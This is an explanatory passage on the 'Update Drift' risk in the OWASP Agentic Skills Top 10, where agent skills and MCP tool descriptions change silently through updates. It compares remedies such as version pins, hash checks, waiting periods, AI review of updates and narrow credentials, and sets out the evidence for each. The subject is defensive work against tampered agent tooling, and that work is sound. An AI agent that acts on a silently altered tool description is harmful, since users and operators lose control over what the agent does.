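Update Drift is the seventh entry in the OWASP Agentic Skills Top 10. OWASP rates it medium and gives fixed versions and hash checks as the main remedy. SecureFlag's *Inside the OWASP Agentic Skills Top 10* (2026) describes the risk as automatic updates with no way to control which version is in use. That description is too broad, since some hosts support commit pins, but it fits many ordinary installations. Fixing versions solves only part of the problem, because a company still needs a rule for when to update them.

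trackr.live maps changed tool descriptions to controls in SP 800-53, a general catalogue of security controls from NIST, the US standards agency. The controls cover supply chains, configuration changes, integrity checks and minimum access. The mapping is trackr.live's own, not NIST advice about MCP, but it could help a US agency or contractor fit agent tools into rules it already follows.

Few of these measures have test results behind them, and the best evidence comes from ordinary packages:

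| Measure | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Waiting period | Santos-Grueiro's replay of 41 malicious package releases; no comparable test on skills |
| Refusing weaker evidence of origin | The same replay, plus installation tests on 1,997 npm packages |
| AI review of each update | In use at Docker, which reports flaws found but no detection rate |
| Network restrictions | StepSecurity's account of its own product during real attacks |
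| Private registries and approved lists | Working products, with no measurement of attacks prevented |
| Comparing version numbers with tool text | Advice from trackr.live |
| Revocation checks and inventories | Advice from OWASP |
| Narrow credentials | Advice from trackr.live, though the limit follows directly from what the key can open |
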